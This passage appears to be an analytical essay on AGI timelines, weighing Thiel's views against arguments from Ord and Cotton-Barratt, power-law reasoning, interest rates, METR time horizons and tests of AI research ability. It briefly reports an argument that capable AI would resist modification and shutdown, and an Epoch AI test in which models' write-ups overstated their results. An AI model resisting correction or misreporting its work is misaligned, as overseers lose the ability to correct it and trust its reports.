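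Ord argued that some work is more valuable when done early, such as training people, correcting a mistaken strategy or persuading others to join. He guessed that an hour of building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring a thousand people at the last minute may not make up for lost decades. He was least sure of this last point, because the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years.

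A later addition to Ord's essay credits Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with another reason to start some direct research early. If AGI comes late, many people will have had time to work on its safety. If it comes soon, only those working now can help, and there are few of them, so each one matters more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula comparing work for an early arrival, within 20 years, with work for a late one, 20 to 70 years away:

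value of early-arrival work ÷ value of late-arrival work = P × N × R

P is the probability of an early arrival divided by the probability of a late one. N compares how relevant present work would be in each case, to account for nearsightedness. R is the total effort people will have made by the time of a late arrival, divided by the total for an early one. He included R because he assumed that doubling the effort on a problem halves what an extra researcher contributes.

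The median estimates from Cotton-Barratt's colleagues were 0.22 for P, 1.5 for N and 10 for R, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early arrival was only about a fifth as likely as late arrival, but extra work on it still came out roughly three times as valuable. At most eight people gave estimates, and those for R ranged from 1.4 to 30. When he instead counted only how present work attracts future work, work on late arrival came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

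Anna and Ben would get very different answers from his first formula. Anna gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2034 and a 28% chance of arriving between then and 2084, so her P is about 0.53. With the same N and R, work for an early arrival is about eight times as valuable as work for a late one. Ben's figures are 0.4% and 26%, so for him work for an early arrival is only about a quarter as valuable as work for a late one. Although both have a median arrival date of 2100, Anna should fund research on current systems, while Ben should train students.

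### What the early research contributed

Safety research from before 2015 provides a test of these arguments, because most of the researchers had in mind different systems from those that followed. Much of MIRI's technical work at the time concerned idealised reasoners, for example how a machine should make decisions or trust an improved version of itself. Developers of today's language models mainly train them on human ratings and written principles, test them for dangerous behaviour and try to interpret the activity inside them. Few of these methods draw much on the mathematics of idealised reasoners, which fits Ord's low estimate of the value of specific early research.

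Training on human ratings grew out of earlier work, mostly in ordinary AI research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. Others had already studied how machines could learn goals from people, including Ng and Russell, who wrote a paper together in 2000 on inferring a goal from observed behaviour. This history supports Russell's case, since researchers made progress on a relevant problem long before anyone had a language model to apply their work to. But they did not need to imagine a superintelligence to find the problem worth studying, which supports Ng's case.

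The early warnings contributed more to the questions researchers ask. Muehlhauser argued in 2014 that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from changing that goal. His argument described behaviour to look for, though not how to prevent it, and developers now test their models for resistance to modification and shutdown. Those tests were not possible until models were capable of the behaviour, as Hanson would have expected.

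The clearest evidence that early recruitment helps comes from slightly later. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe in about 2016 and not knowing what he meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out. Ord helped build the movement he is judging, and some of those people would have entered the field anyway once AI became prominent. Even so, a government that wanted experienced advisers in 2023 could not have trained them that year.

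Early concern also brought together people who wanted to make AI safe and people who wanted to build it, an effect that neither Ord's essay nor Cotton-Barratt's formula includes. DeepMind found an early investor in Thiel through Yudkowsky, so the people trying to prepare for AGI may also have left themselves less time to do it.

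## Do power-law returns count against Thiel's view?

When Thiel invested in DeepMind, he followed a rule he teaches in *Zero to One*. A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies, most of which disappoint, and makes nearly all its money from one or two. Investors should therefore judge a company by how large it could become, even if it will probably fail. This rule is hard to reconcile with leaving strong AI to the 22nd century. If a few extreme cases outweigh all the others, a technology that might be the most extreme case deserves attention even from people who expect little of it.

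### The power law in venture capital

Fisher (2018) summarises the chapter in which Thiel explains this rule. Many venture investors assume that companies' success follows a bell curve, as people's heights do, so they spread their money widely. At Founders Fund, Facebook returned more than all the other investments combined. According to the book, the second-best investment, Palantir, was on course to return more than all the rest combined, excluding Facebook.

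Thiel concluded that a fund should invest only in companies that could each return the value of the whole fund. Even Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Instagram failed this test. The venture firm put $250,000 into the photo-sharing app and got back $78 million, 312 times as much. But its fund held $1.5 billion, so it would have needed about 19 such successes just to recover its money. Founders Fund invests each year's money in only about six companies, each with some chance of vast success.

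Facebook was one of the most profitable venture investments in history, so the returns of one fund that owned it are weak evidence about venture capital in general. Thiel also said that the dozen largest technology companies, all of which began with venture funding, were worth more in 2014 than all other technology companies combined. A speaker in STVP's *Dare to Do Legendary Things* (2024), a talk at Stanford, said that more than 10,000 startups appear in a typical year and that ten of them create 97% of the exit value, the money owners receive when a company is sold or lists its shares.

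The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest case has size m, the fraction of cases larger than x is (m/x)^a, where a is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means more giants. The top fraction p of cases then holds this share of the total:

share = p^(1 − 1/a)

A case in the top fraction p is at least p^(−1/a) times as large as the smallest case overall. In a Pareto distribution, the average of all cases above any threshold is the same multiple of that threshold, so the top group's average is p^(−1/a) times the overall average. Multiplying that ratio by p, the group's size, gives the formula for the group's share of the total.

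| Tail exponent a | Share held by the top 1% | Share held by the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 53% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 58% |
| 2 | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 34% |

By comparison, the tallest 1% of men account for only about 1.1% of men's total height. At the other extreme, the Stanford speaker's figures imply an exponent of about 1.004. That estimate is rough at best, because most startups end up worth nothing and a Pareto distribution can't include zeros. The formula fails when the exponent is 1 or less, because the average never settles as more companies are added. A new giant company can be worth more than all the earlier ones combined.

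AI researchers also talk about power laws, but they usually mean scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it. With an exponent of 0.05, about what OpenAI researchers measured for language models in 2020, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. Scaling laws can help predict how fast AI will improve, but not whether it will outweigh other technologies.

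### From companies to technologies

The objection to Thiel extends his rule from companies to technologies. It is an inference from his book rather than the argument of any particular critic:

1. The effects of technologies follow a power law, as the returns on startups do.
2. Under a power law, the largest case can outweigh all the others together.
3. AI is the leading candidate for the largest case.
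4. So AI deserves most of the attention that people give to new technologies, even if it will probably disappoint.

Thiel comes close to accepting the first two premises. In the same chapter, he writes that power laws appear throughout nature and society, including in earthquakes and cities, and that one market will probably be better than all others.

Many investors behave as if they accept the third. By Crunchbase's count, AI companies took about half of the world's venture funding in 2025, and in October of that year the chipmaker Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has outpaced the broader American market since 2015, and that the gap has widened since 2023. But investors look for profit, so their investments are evidence only of which technology they expect to be most valuable, not of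 which they think most dangerous.

Suppose ten technologies are in development. Nine of them will each do 1 unit of harm. The tenth has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units and will otherwise do none. Its expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, compared with 9 for the others combined, so it accounts for 50 of 59 units, or 85%. A prediction that the tenth technology will be harmless has a 95% chance of being right, but anyone who ignores the technology for that reason ignores most of the expected harm. The tenth technology would account for more than half of the expected harm at any probability above 0.9%.

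In this example, "it probably won't happen" is a poor reason for neglect. To justify giving more attention to the other nine, a sceptic must either be more than 99.1% sure that the tenth is safe or show that working on it would achieve little. If a safety programme could lower the chance of disaster from 5% to 4%, it would prevent 10 units of expected harm, which is more than the total from the other nine. But if nobody knows how to lower the chance, the money would do more good elsewhere.

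The objection tells against Thiel's priority claim, and leaves his timing claim alone.

### Do profits tell us anything about harms?

A venture investor can lose only the money invested but can gain hundreds of times as much, so a fund can survive even if five of its six companies fail. A society that takes large risks with technology has no such limit on its losses, because one bad enough outcome could leave it unable to try again.

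If the investor's rule is applied only to AI's benefits, it would even support Thiel's advice to accelerate AI development. AI might produce more wealth than everything else combined, so under this rule society should back it and accept the failures. The opposite conclusion requires evidence that the harms of technology also have a heavy tail.

Some natural harms follow a power law. Earthquakes one magnitude higher are about ten times rarer but release about 32 times as much energy, so a few huge ones account for most of the energy. Technology's record is less clear. The atomic bombs of 1945 killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people, and nobody has used one in war since, while road crashes kill more than a million people every year. People still fear nuclear weapons more than cars because of what a large war could do, and a curve fitted to past deaths would not show that.

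The first premise therefore goes beyond the evidence, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The example of the ten technologies requires only one possible harm that is large enough and likely enough, whatever the overall distribution looks like. The power law is useful mainly for showing that Thiel already reasons this way about money, since he would not reject a company merely because it will probably fail.

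### Could anyone pick the outlier in advance?

Investors often can't tell which company will dominate until it has grown. Thiel gave a good example in his 2008 *Policy Review* essay *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, excerpted in *Peter Thiel's Optimistic Thought Experiment* (Casnocha, 2008). He observed that Google, the largest of the new internet businesses, had barely been noticed in early 2000. Investors in 2000 were right that the internet would be huge but wrong about which companies would win.

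It may therefore be easier to pick an important technology than an important company. Millicosm quotes Thiel's warning that no sector is so important that merely taking part in it is enough to build a great company. But that warning is about profit, and competition can leave most AI companies without any even if AI changes the world.

Predictions about dangerous technologies have also gone wrong. The blogger jacksonw, in *X-Risk, Anthropics, & Peter Thiel's Investment Thesis*, quotes the 2008 essay's list of possible catastrophes. The list includes "murderous robots", runaway global warming, a cross between Ebola and smallpox, nuclear bombs in briefcases, and tiny machines that dissolve the living world into "gray goo". Someone who had to choose one danger in 2008 might have chosen the tiny machines, which few people worry about now.

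A government could prepare for several of the worst dangers at once, just as Thiel's own fund backs about six companies because he can't be sure which will succeed. This weakens the conclusion that AI deserves *most* of the attention. Thiel would count a totalitarian world government among the worst dangers. If it too had a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, total expected harm in the example would rise to 109 units, and the tenth technology's share would fall from 85% to 46%. The objection is a reason not to neglect AI, but it can't show that AI is the worst danger.

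### Tiny chances of enormous harms

The same arithmetic can lead to absurd conclusions. If the tenth technology could do a million units of harm instead of a thousand, it would outweigh the other nine even if the probability of that harm were only about one in 110,000. Anyone could then make a fear look more important by imagining a bigger disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to justify handing over the wallet.

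In his Miami interview, published by Conversations with Tyler, Thiel made a related complaint about investors. He imagined one with no idea what to back who sets up a desk on South Beach and writes a cheque to everybody who walks up. Thiel called this "a formula for losing all your money" and compared it to writing lottery tickets. He might object in the same way to someone who multiplies an invented probability by an invented harm, because that person isn't really thinking about the technology.

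This is a fair criticism of unsupported numbers. But the South Beach investor's mistake is failing to study the companies, and the remedy is to examine them more closely.

The probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are also far from minuscule. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey in which the median answer from machine learning researchers was a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, and expertise in building AI may not help much in predicting its consequences. But even a tenth of that figure is 1%, which is far larger than the probabilities that make Pascal's mugging absurd.

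Thiel has never committed to a probability of his own, so his view can't be shown to fall below 0.9% or any other threshold. But his pessimism about friendly AI suggests that he would put the danger from a superhuman machine, if one were ever built, well above 0.9%.

Very small probabilities are a poor guide for Thiel's side of the argument too. Someone could claim that a single AI safety rule has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to permanent world tyranny, and multiply that by the harm to every future generation. Since both sides can make this kind of calculation, it doesn't favour either.

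### "Why is AI going to be the only technology that matters?"

Thiel came close to answering the objection in Miami, when an audience member asked what forces could stop AI and who might exploit them. He challenged the premise, asking "why is AI going to be the only technology that matters?" He argued that saying only the next generation of large language models matters already means accepting a future with only a few players, which he found uncomfortable.

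He linked this to his stagnation thesis. In the 1960s, he said, "technology" meant new medicines, spaceships, supersonic planes and the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution as well as computing. The word had since narrowed to computing, and he feared it might narrow further to mean only AI.

This reply to the power-law objection has two weaknesses. First, the objection doesn't depend on AI being the *only* technology that matters. In the example, the other nine still account for 15% of the expected harm. Second, Thiel gives a reason to dislike a world in which one technology dominates, not a reason to doubt that we live in one. In his book, he tells founders to face the power law whether or not they find it fair.

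A better version of the reply is that a technology's importance depends partly on what people do with the others. Suppose the figures in the example measured expected benefits, with AI at 50 and the nine other technologies at 1 each. If society invested enough in medicine, reactors and aircraft to raise each of the nine to 10, AI's share of the benefits would fall from 85% to 36%. Someone who wants progress in many fields has good reason to resist the idea that everything depends on AI.

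The same reasoning doesn't work for harms. Faster aircraft would leave the tenth technology's expected harm at 50. Some other technologies might lower it, as better vaccines would if the danger were an AI-designed virus. But people would have to choose them for that purpose, which requires thinking about AI's dangers.

Thiel's later view that AI is the only source of growth also makes his question harder to use as a defence. If he is right, AI is the outlier at least in its benefits, and his complaint is that everything else is weak.

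### Why investors can ignore the end of the world

Investors might not notice if AI were likely to cause a catastrophe, even though they have so much to lose. Thiel's 2008 essay explains why. He was puzzled that newspapers reported terrible dangers on their front pages while the stock market, apart from occasional setbacks, kept rising.

Thiel defined a "secular apocalypse" as a world where capitalism fails, which includes human extinction but also wars and crises bad enough to stop free markets from working. He argued that an investor who expects such an event can't profit from it, because even gold in a locked chest would be worthless with nothing left to buy. The same investor will have missed years of gains if it never comes.

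Thiel illustrated the effect on prices with a share that would be worth $100 if civilisation succeeded, an outcome he gave a one-in-ten chance. In theory the share is worth $10. But it is worth $100 in every world where investors survive to sell it, so he suggested they might pay any price between $10 and $100.

The right price depends on what else the buyer could do with the money. The catastrophe would wipe out a bank deposit too, so if that is the alternative, the probability of catastrophe makes no difference to the choice and the buyer can pay up to $100. If the alternative is a holiday this summer, the buyer gives up a guaranteed pleasure for a one-in-ten chance of $100 and should pay only $10. Fear of catastrophe should therefore affect how much people save more than which investments they choose.

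Thiel's second explanation was that people who bet on disaster lose money for as long as it doesn't happen, so after a long boom they have little left to invest. Market prices reflect opinions in proportion to the money behind them, so a pessimist who has been wrong for 20 years hardly affects prices, even if the danger has grown.

These effects are large only when catastrophe is likely. jacksonw doubts that a 2% risk of collapse this century would distort markets much, but thinks it would justify an enormous effort at prevention. A 2% chance of losing everything would reduce the value of a $100 share to $98, and share prices often move that much in a day. A 2% risk could therefore exist even when markets are calm, although it is more than twice the 0.9% at which the tenth technology in the example becomes the main danger.

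The same argument applies to the danger that worries Thiel more, a totalitarian world government. Such a government might also seize or cancel existing investments, as jacksonw points out, so calm markets are equally weak evidence that no such government is coming.

Investors also have a reason to ignore disasters that fall mainly on other people. Suppose a stake of $1 million in an AI company has a 10% chance of paying $100 million and otherwise pays nothing. The expected payment is $10 million, so the investor gains $9 million on average. Now suppose that half of the 10% of outcomes just below success are worse than they looked: there is a 5% chance that the company fails in a way that costs society L million dollars. The investor can't lose more than the stake, so the average gain is still $9 million. For society as a whole, including the investor, it is:

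9 − 0.05 × L

This is negative once L exceeds 180, so a disaster costing more than $180 million would make the investment bad for society. A purely self-interested investor would still make it even if the cost were $180 billion. Courts can reduce the problem by making companies pay for the damage they do, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed most of the economy.

Even an investor who expects to die in the disaster may see little reason to stay out, because refusing to invest protects nobody if someone else buys the shares. Thiel invested in DeepMind while he was giving money to MIRI. His investments in AI are therefore poor evidence that he thought it safe.

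Thiel thought it would be an abdication for investors to forget about the apocalypse. His "optimistic thought experiment" was to ask what would have to happen for the world to avoid disaster, and then invest in whatever would do surprisingly well in that world. jacksonw gives the example of a vaccine technology that would be very useful in a pandemic. Investors who never think about pandemics will undervalue it. Someone following this advice might buy AI shares while believing that AI was more likely than not to end in catastrophe.

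### What interest rates might reveal

If fear of catastrophe affects saving, it should affect interest rates. Chow and colleagues argue that the prospect of transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. A standard approximation is:

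r = ρ + x + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. With growth at 2% and a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 13%.

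Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results with ordinary bonds, using surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries. People in these countries have never expected growth of 30% a year, so applying the result to AGI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

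In the original version of the argument, a forum post from January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same reasoning in an appendix to suggest that investors did not expect AGI within 20 years.

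Low interest rates are better evidence against confident predictions of extinction than against small risks of it. In the same model, if investors see a 50% chance of extinction within 30 years, the yearly return on a 30-year bond rises by about 2.3 percentage points, which would be hard to miss. A 10% chance adds only about 0.35 points, and a 2% chance less than 0.07. Changes that small would be hidden by the effects of government borrowing, central bank policy and other influences on rates. So even if markets are perfectly informed, low rates are compatible with a risk that would justify a great deal of safety work.

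Markets may also be badly informed, because it is hard to profit from correcting them. Someone who expects AGI soon could borrow heavily and spend the money, but one person's spending won't move the world's interest rates. A more promising bet is to sell long-term bonds and wait for other investors to change their minds. If the rate on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 2% to 4%, its price would fall by about 44%. But the bet pays off only if opinion shifts well before AGI arrives, because a sudden breakthrough could leave the investor dead, or so rich that the winnings hardly matter.

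Economists also dispute whether AGI would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that different kinds of economic growth can affect saving differently. People may save less if they expect growth to give them plenty of the same goods, but they may save more if they expect it to bring a drug that adds 20 healthy years and want to be able to afford it.

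Two papers by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, show how much predictions about AI's effect on interest rates depend on the model. In the first, Maresca (2025) assumes that households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and finds that this could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. In the second, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he finds that the rate on safe investments could fall to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. One possible explanation is that workers who fear losing their wages buy bonds to keep their savings safe, and this demand drives rates down.

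In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how bond markets reacted to major model releases by five laboratories in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around the release dates and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome. They can't tell which extreme, because "doom" and "bliss" affect bond prices in the same way, since money is useless to people who have died and nearly useless to people who already have everything they want.

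The results are puzzling if taken literally. Björkegren (2025) calculates in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that they add up to a fall of about three percentage points in the yearly chance of doom or bliss. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 3%, or about 60% over 30 years. That is hard to reconcile with the low long-term interest rates of January 2023.

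Björkegren then repeated the study with 47 models, including 23 open ones, whose trained weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release but rose by about as much around the typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. Forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved in much the same way after both kinds of release. If bond investors were reacting to progress towards AGI, yields should have moved similarly after both. Investors may instead have been reacting to who would profit from the models, or to unrelated news that arrived at the same time.

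Share prices are also hard to interpret. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* had read many analysts' reports and found that even the optimists valued AI as a fairly normal extension of computers and the internet. Investors could therefore agree with Thiel about how big AI is and still pay high prices for AI companies.

They might also pay high prices out of fear. In a model by Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25% poorer. AI companies do well when this happens, so their shares partly insure households against it. A 1% chance of such a leap in each period is enough to make AI shares about twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as other shares. Chen had AI agents write most of the paper and warns that one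 of its propositions is wrong as written, though that proposition concerns whether households would try to block AI. The model also includes the possibility of extinction, which makes AI shares less attractive as insurance because they would then pay nothing. AI share prices could therefore rise because investors hope for profit or fear losing their jobs, while a growing fear of extinction would tend to limit the rise.

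## What do forecasts and AI's progress say about the timing?

Bond and share prices are compatible with almost any date for AGI, so researchers' expectations and the pace of AI progress are a better test of Thiel's 22nd-century forecast. By November 2026, some experienced forecasters thought AI would overtake human AI researchers in 2027.

### What AI researchers expected

Thiel's forecast was later than the field's, though by less than it seems. The highly cited researchers who answered the 2013 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. In 2016 AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. It asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. It asked both questions again in 2022 and 2023.

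| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would also beat them in every occupation. The forecast dates for occupations should therefore be no later than those for tasks, yet they are roughly 70 to 100 years later. Thiel wrote about computers replacing people, which is nearer to the question about occupations, and the researchers' 2016 answers to that question agreed with him. But a slight change in the question moved their answers by most of a century, so they had no settled forecast that could agree with his.

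The dates also varied with the wording of the question and where respondents came from. People gave later dates when AI Impacts named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected machines to do every task in about 30 years, while North Americans expected it to take about 74. Only around 15% of the people contacted in 2023 replied. Their forecasts also covered a wide range of dates, with a 10% chance that machines would do every task by 2027.

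Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an otherwise careful report, gives 2047 as the date for "every job", but that date comes from the question about tasks. It also reports that the researchers expected an AI to be able to download and fine-tune an open-source language model by itself as soon as 2028. AI agents were routinely doing this kind of work by 2026.

Some computer scientists had changed their minds about AI risk well before ChatGPT. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *Quickies* in December 2017 that a decade earlier it had been far from obvious that known methods would work so well with faster computers and more data. He thought honesty therefore required him to take AI risk more seriously. He gave no timeline, and he still ranked authoritarianism, climate change and nuclear war as more urgent.

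### How METR measures progress

The best-known measure of recent progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task an AI agent can finish with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it finishes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

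METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of self-contained tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If k is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

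The horizon has grown faster and faster. The first three doubling times in the table come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), and the last comes from METR's November 2026 update.

| Period | Time to double | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
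| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the leading model in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Its successor came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's tasks were too easy to measure it well, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

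A 2,000-hour work year is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, a difference of 5.6 doublings. Those doublings would take 20 months at the current rate, ending in mid-2028, or a little over three years at the long-run rate, ending in early 2030. Neither date is a forecast of AGI, because the tasks are mostly software work with checkable results.

The human times are a weak point. In January, METR (2026) had measured them for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and Faisal reports that the new times are mostly estimates as well. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring about timing, because an error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, which at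 the current rate would shift any date by about four months. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Some of the early growth in AI time horizons was also easier to achieve than the growth rate suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models of 2026 are well past 30 minutes, so their growth is more impressive than the earlier growth.

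### Longer tasks and real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They come with full instructions, and METR compares the AI with someone who, like a new hire, knows nothing about the project. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several powers of ten. At the current rate, horizons grow tenfold each year, so a field where AI's horizon was a thousandth as long as in software would be three years behind if it grew as fast.

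Data from inside AI companies suggest that models may be reliable only on much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work their own staff gave to AI. Faisal reports that Naam estimated the models were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

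A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, which would delay everything by a year and a half and change little else. Naam's more important claim is that between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the charts predicted. If that continues, the delay will lengthen every month. But four months at one company is a short record, and results at the 80% standard are sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of what employees ask for is impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon would look very short even if it were good at everything possible. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is far ahead.

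Other tests support him on what AI can do now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, gave six models work of the kind its own staff do, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, who judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). But models are improving at this kind of work too. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

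### The mathematics of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

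Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The theorem concerns the permanent and the determinant, two similar-looking formulas that turn a square table of numbers into one number. The determinant is easy to compute, and the theorem establishes that no comparably short calculation exists for the permanent. The question had been open since the late 1970s. On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

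These results are strong evidence that AI can sustain a long argument and find ideas that generations of specialists missed. They are also better evidence about general ability than Deep Blue's chess victory, because people also use Claude, a language model, for programming and office work, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

These mathematical results are weaker evidence about work without automatic checks, such as deciding whom to hire. Mathematicians had also already chosen the problems and agreed on what would count as a solution. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, though Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him that month as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A model that is strong at mathematics may not be equally strong even at programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores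 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, but 164 for software, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### Can AI do AI research?

If AI could take over AI research, progress might outpace any forecast based on past trends. Two tests published in October 2026 give conflicting evidence on this.

The first concerns research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave a model a problem such as selecting training data for a language model. The model could only describe experiments. A second AI, the same in every trial, wrote the code, ran the experiments on a single chip and reported the results, so programming skill could not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of chip time. The researchers also hired 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, to work under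 the same conditions without AI advice, and kept the best human attempt on each.

The best expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Opus 5.5 to reach an equally good result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and Opus 5.5 did it at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Measuring efficiency can exaggerate a small lead in quality. Suppose an expert achieves most of their final result in 20 hours and spends another 20 on slight improvements. A model that is only slightly better might pass that final result after 17 hours and so appear more than twice as good. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored chip time and compared final results, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. They had also chosen tasks with quick, clear scores, but the experts had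 the same quick feedback and the model still used it better.

In the second test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the method, did better but still fell short.

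Both results can be right, because the tests measured different skills and the first two models Epoch AI tested were older than Opus 5.5. AI seems good at finding the best solution within a well-defined problem and much worse at inventing a new approach.

Other studies fit this division. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, presents this as early evidence from two cases. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Researchers at Anthropic built a test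 from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. Models picked the proposal that experienced researchers preferred in about 60% of pairs, compared with 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing.

AI can speed up researchers' work without replacing them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a model released four months earlier. The pilot used a single task that was unusually easy to score.

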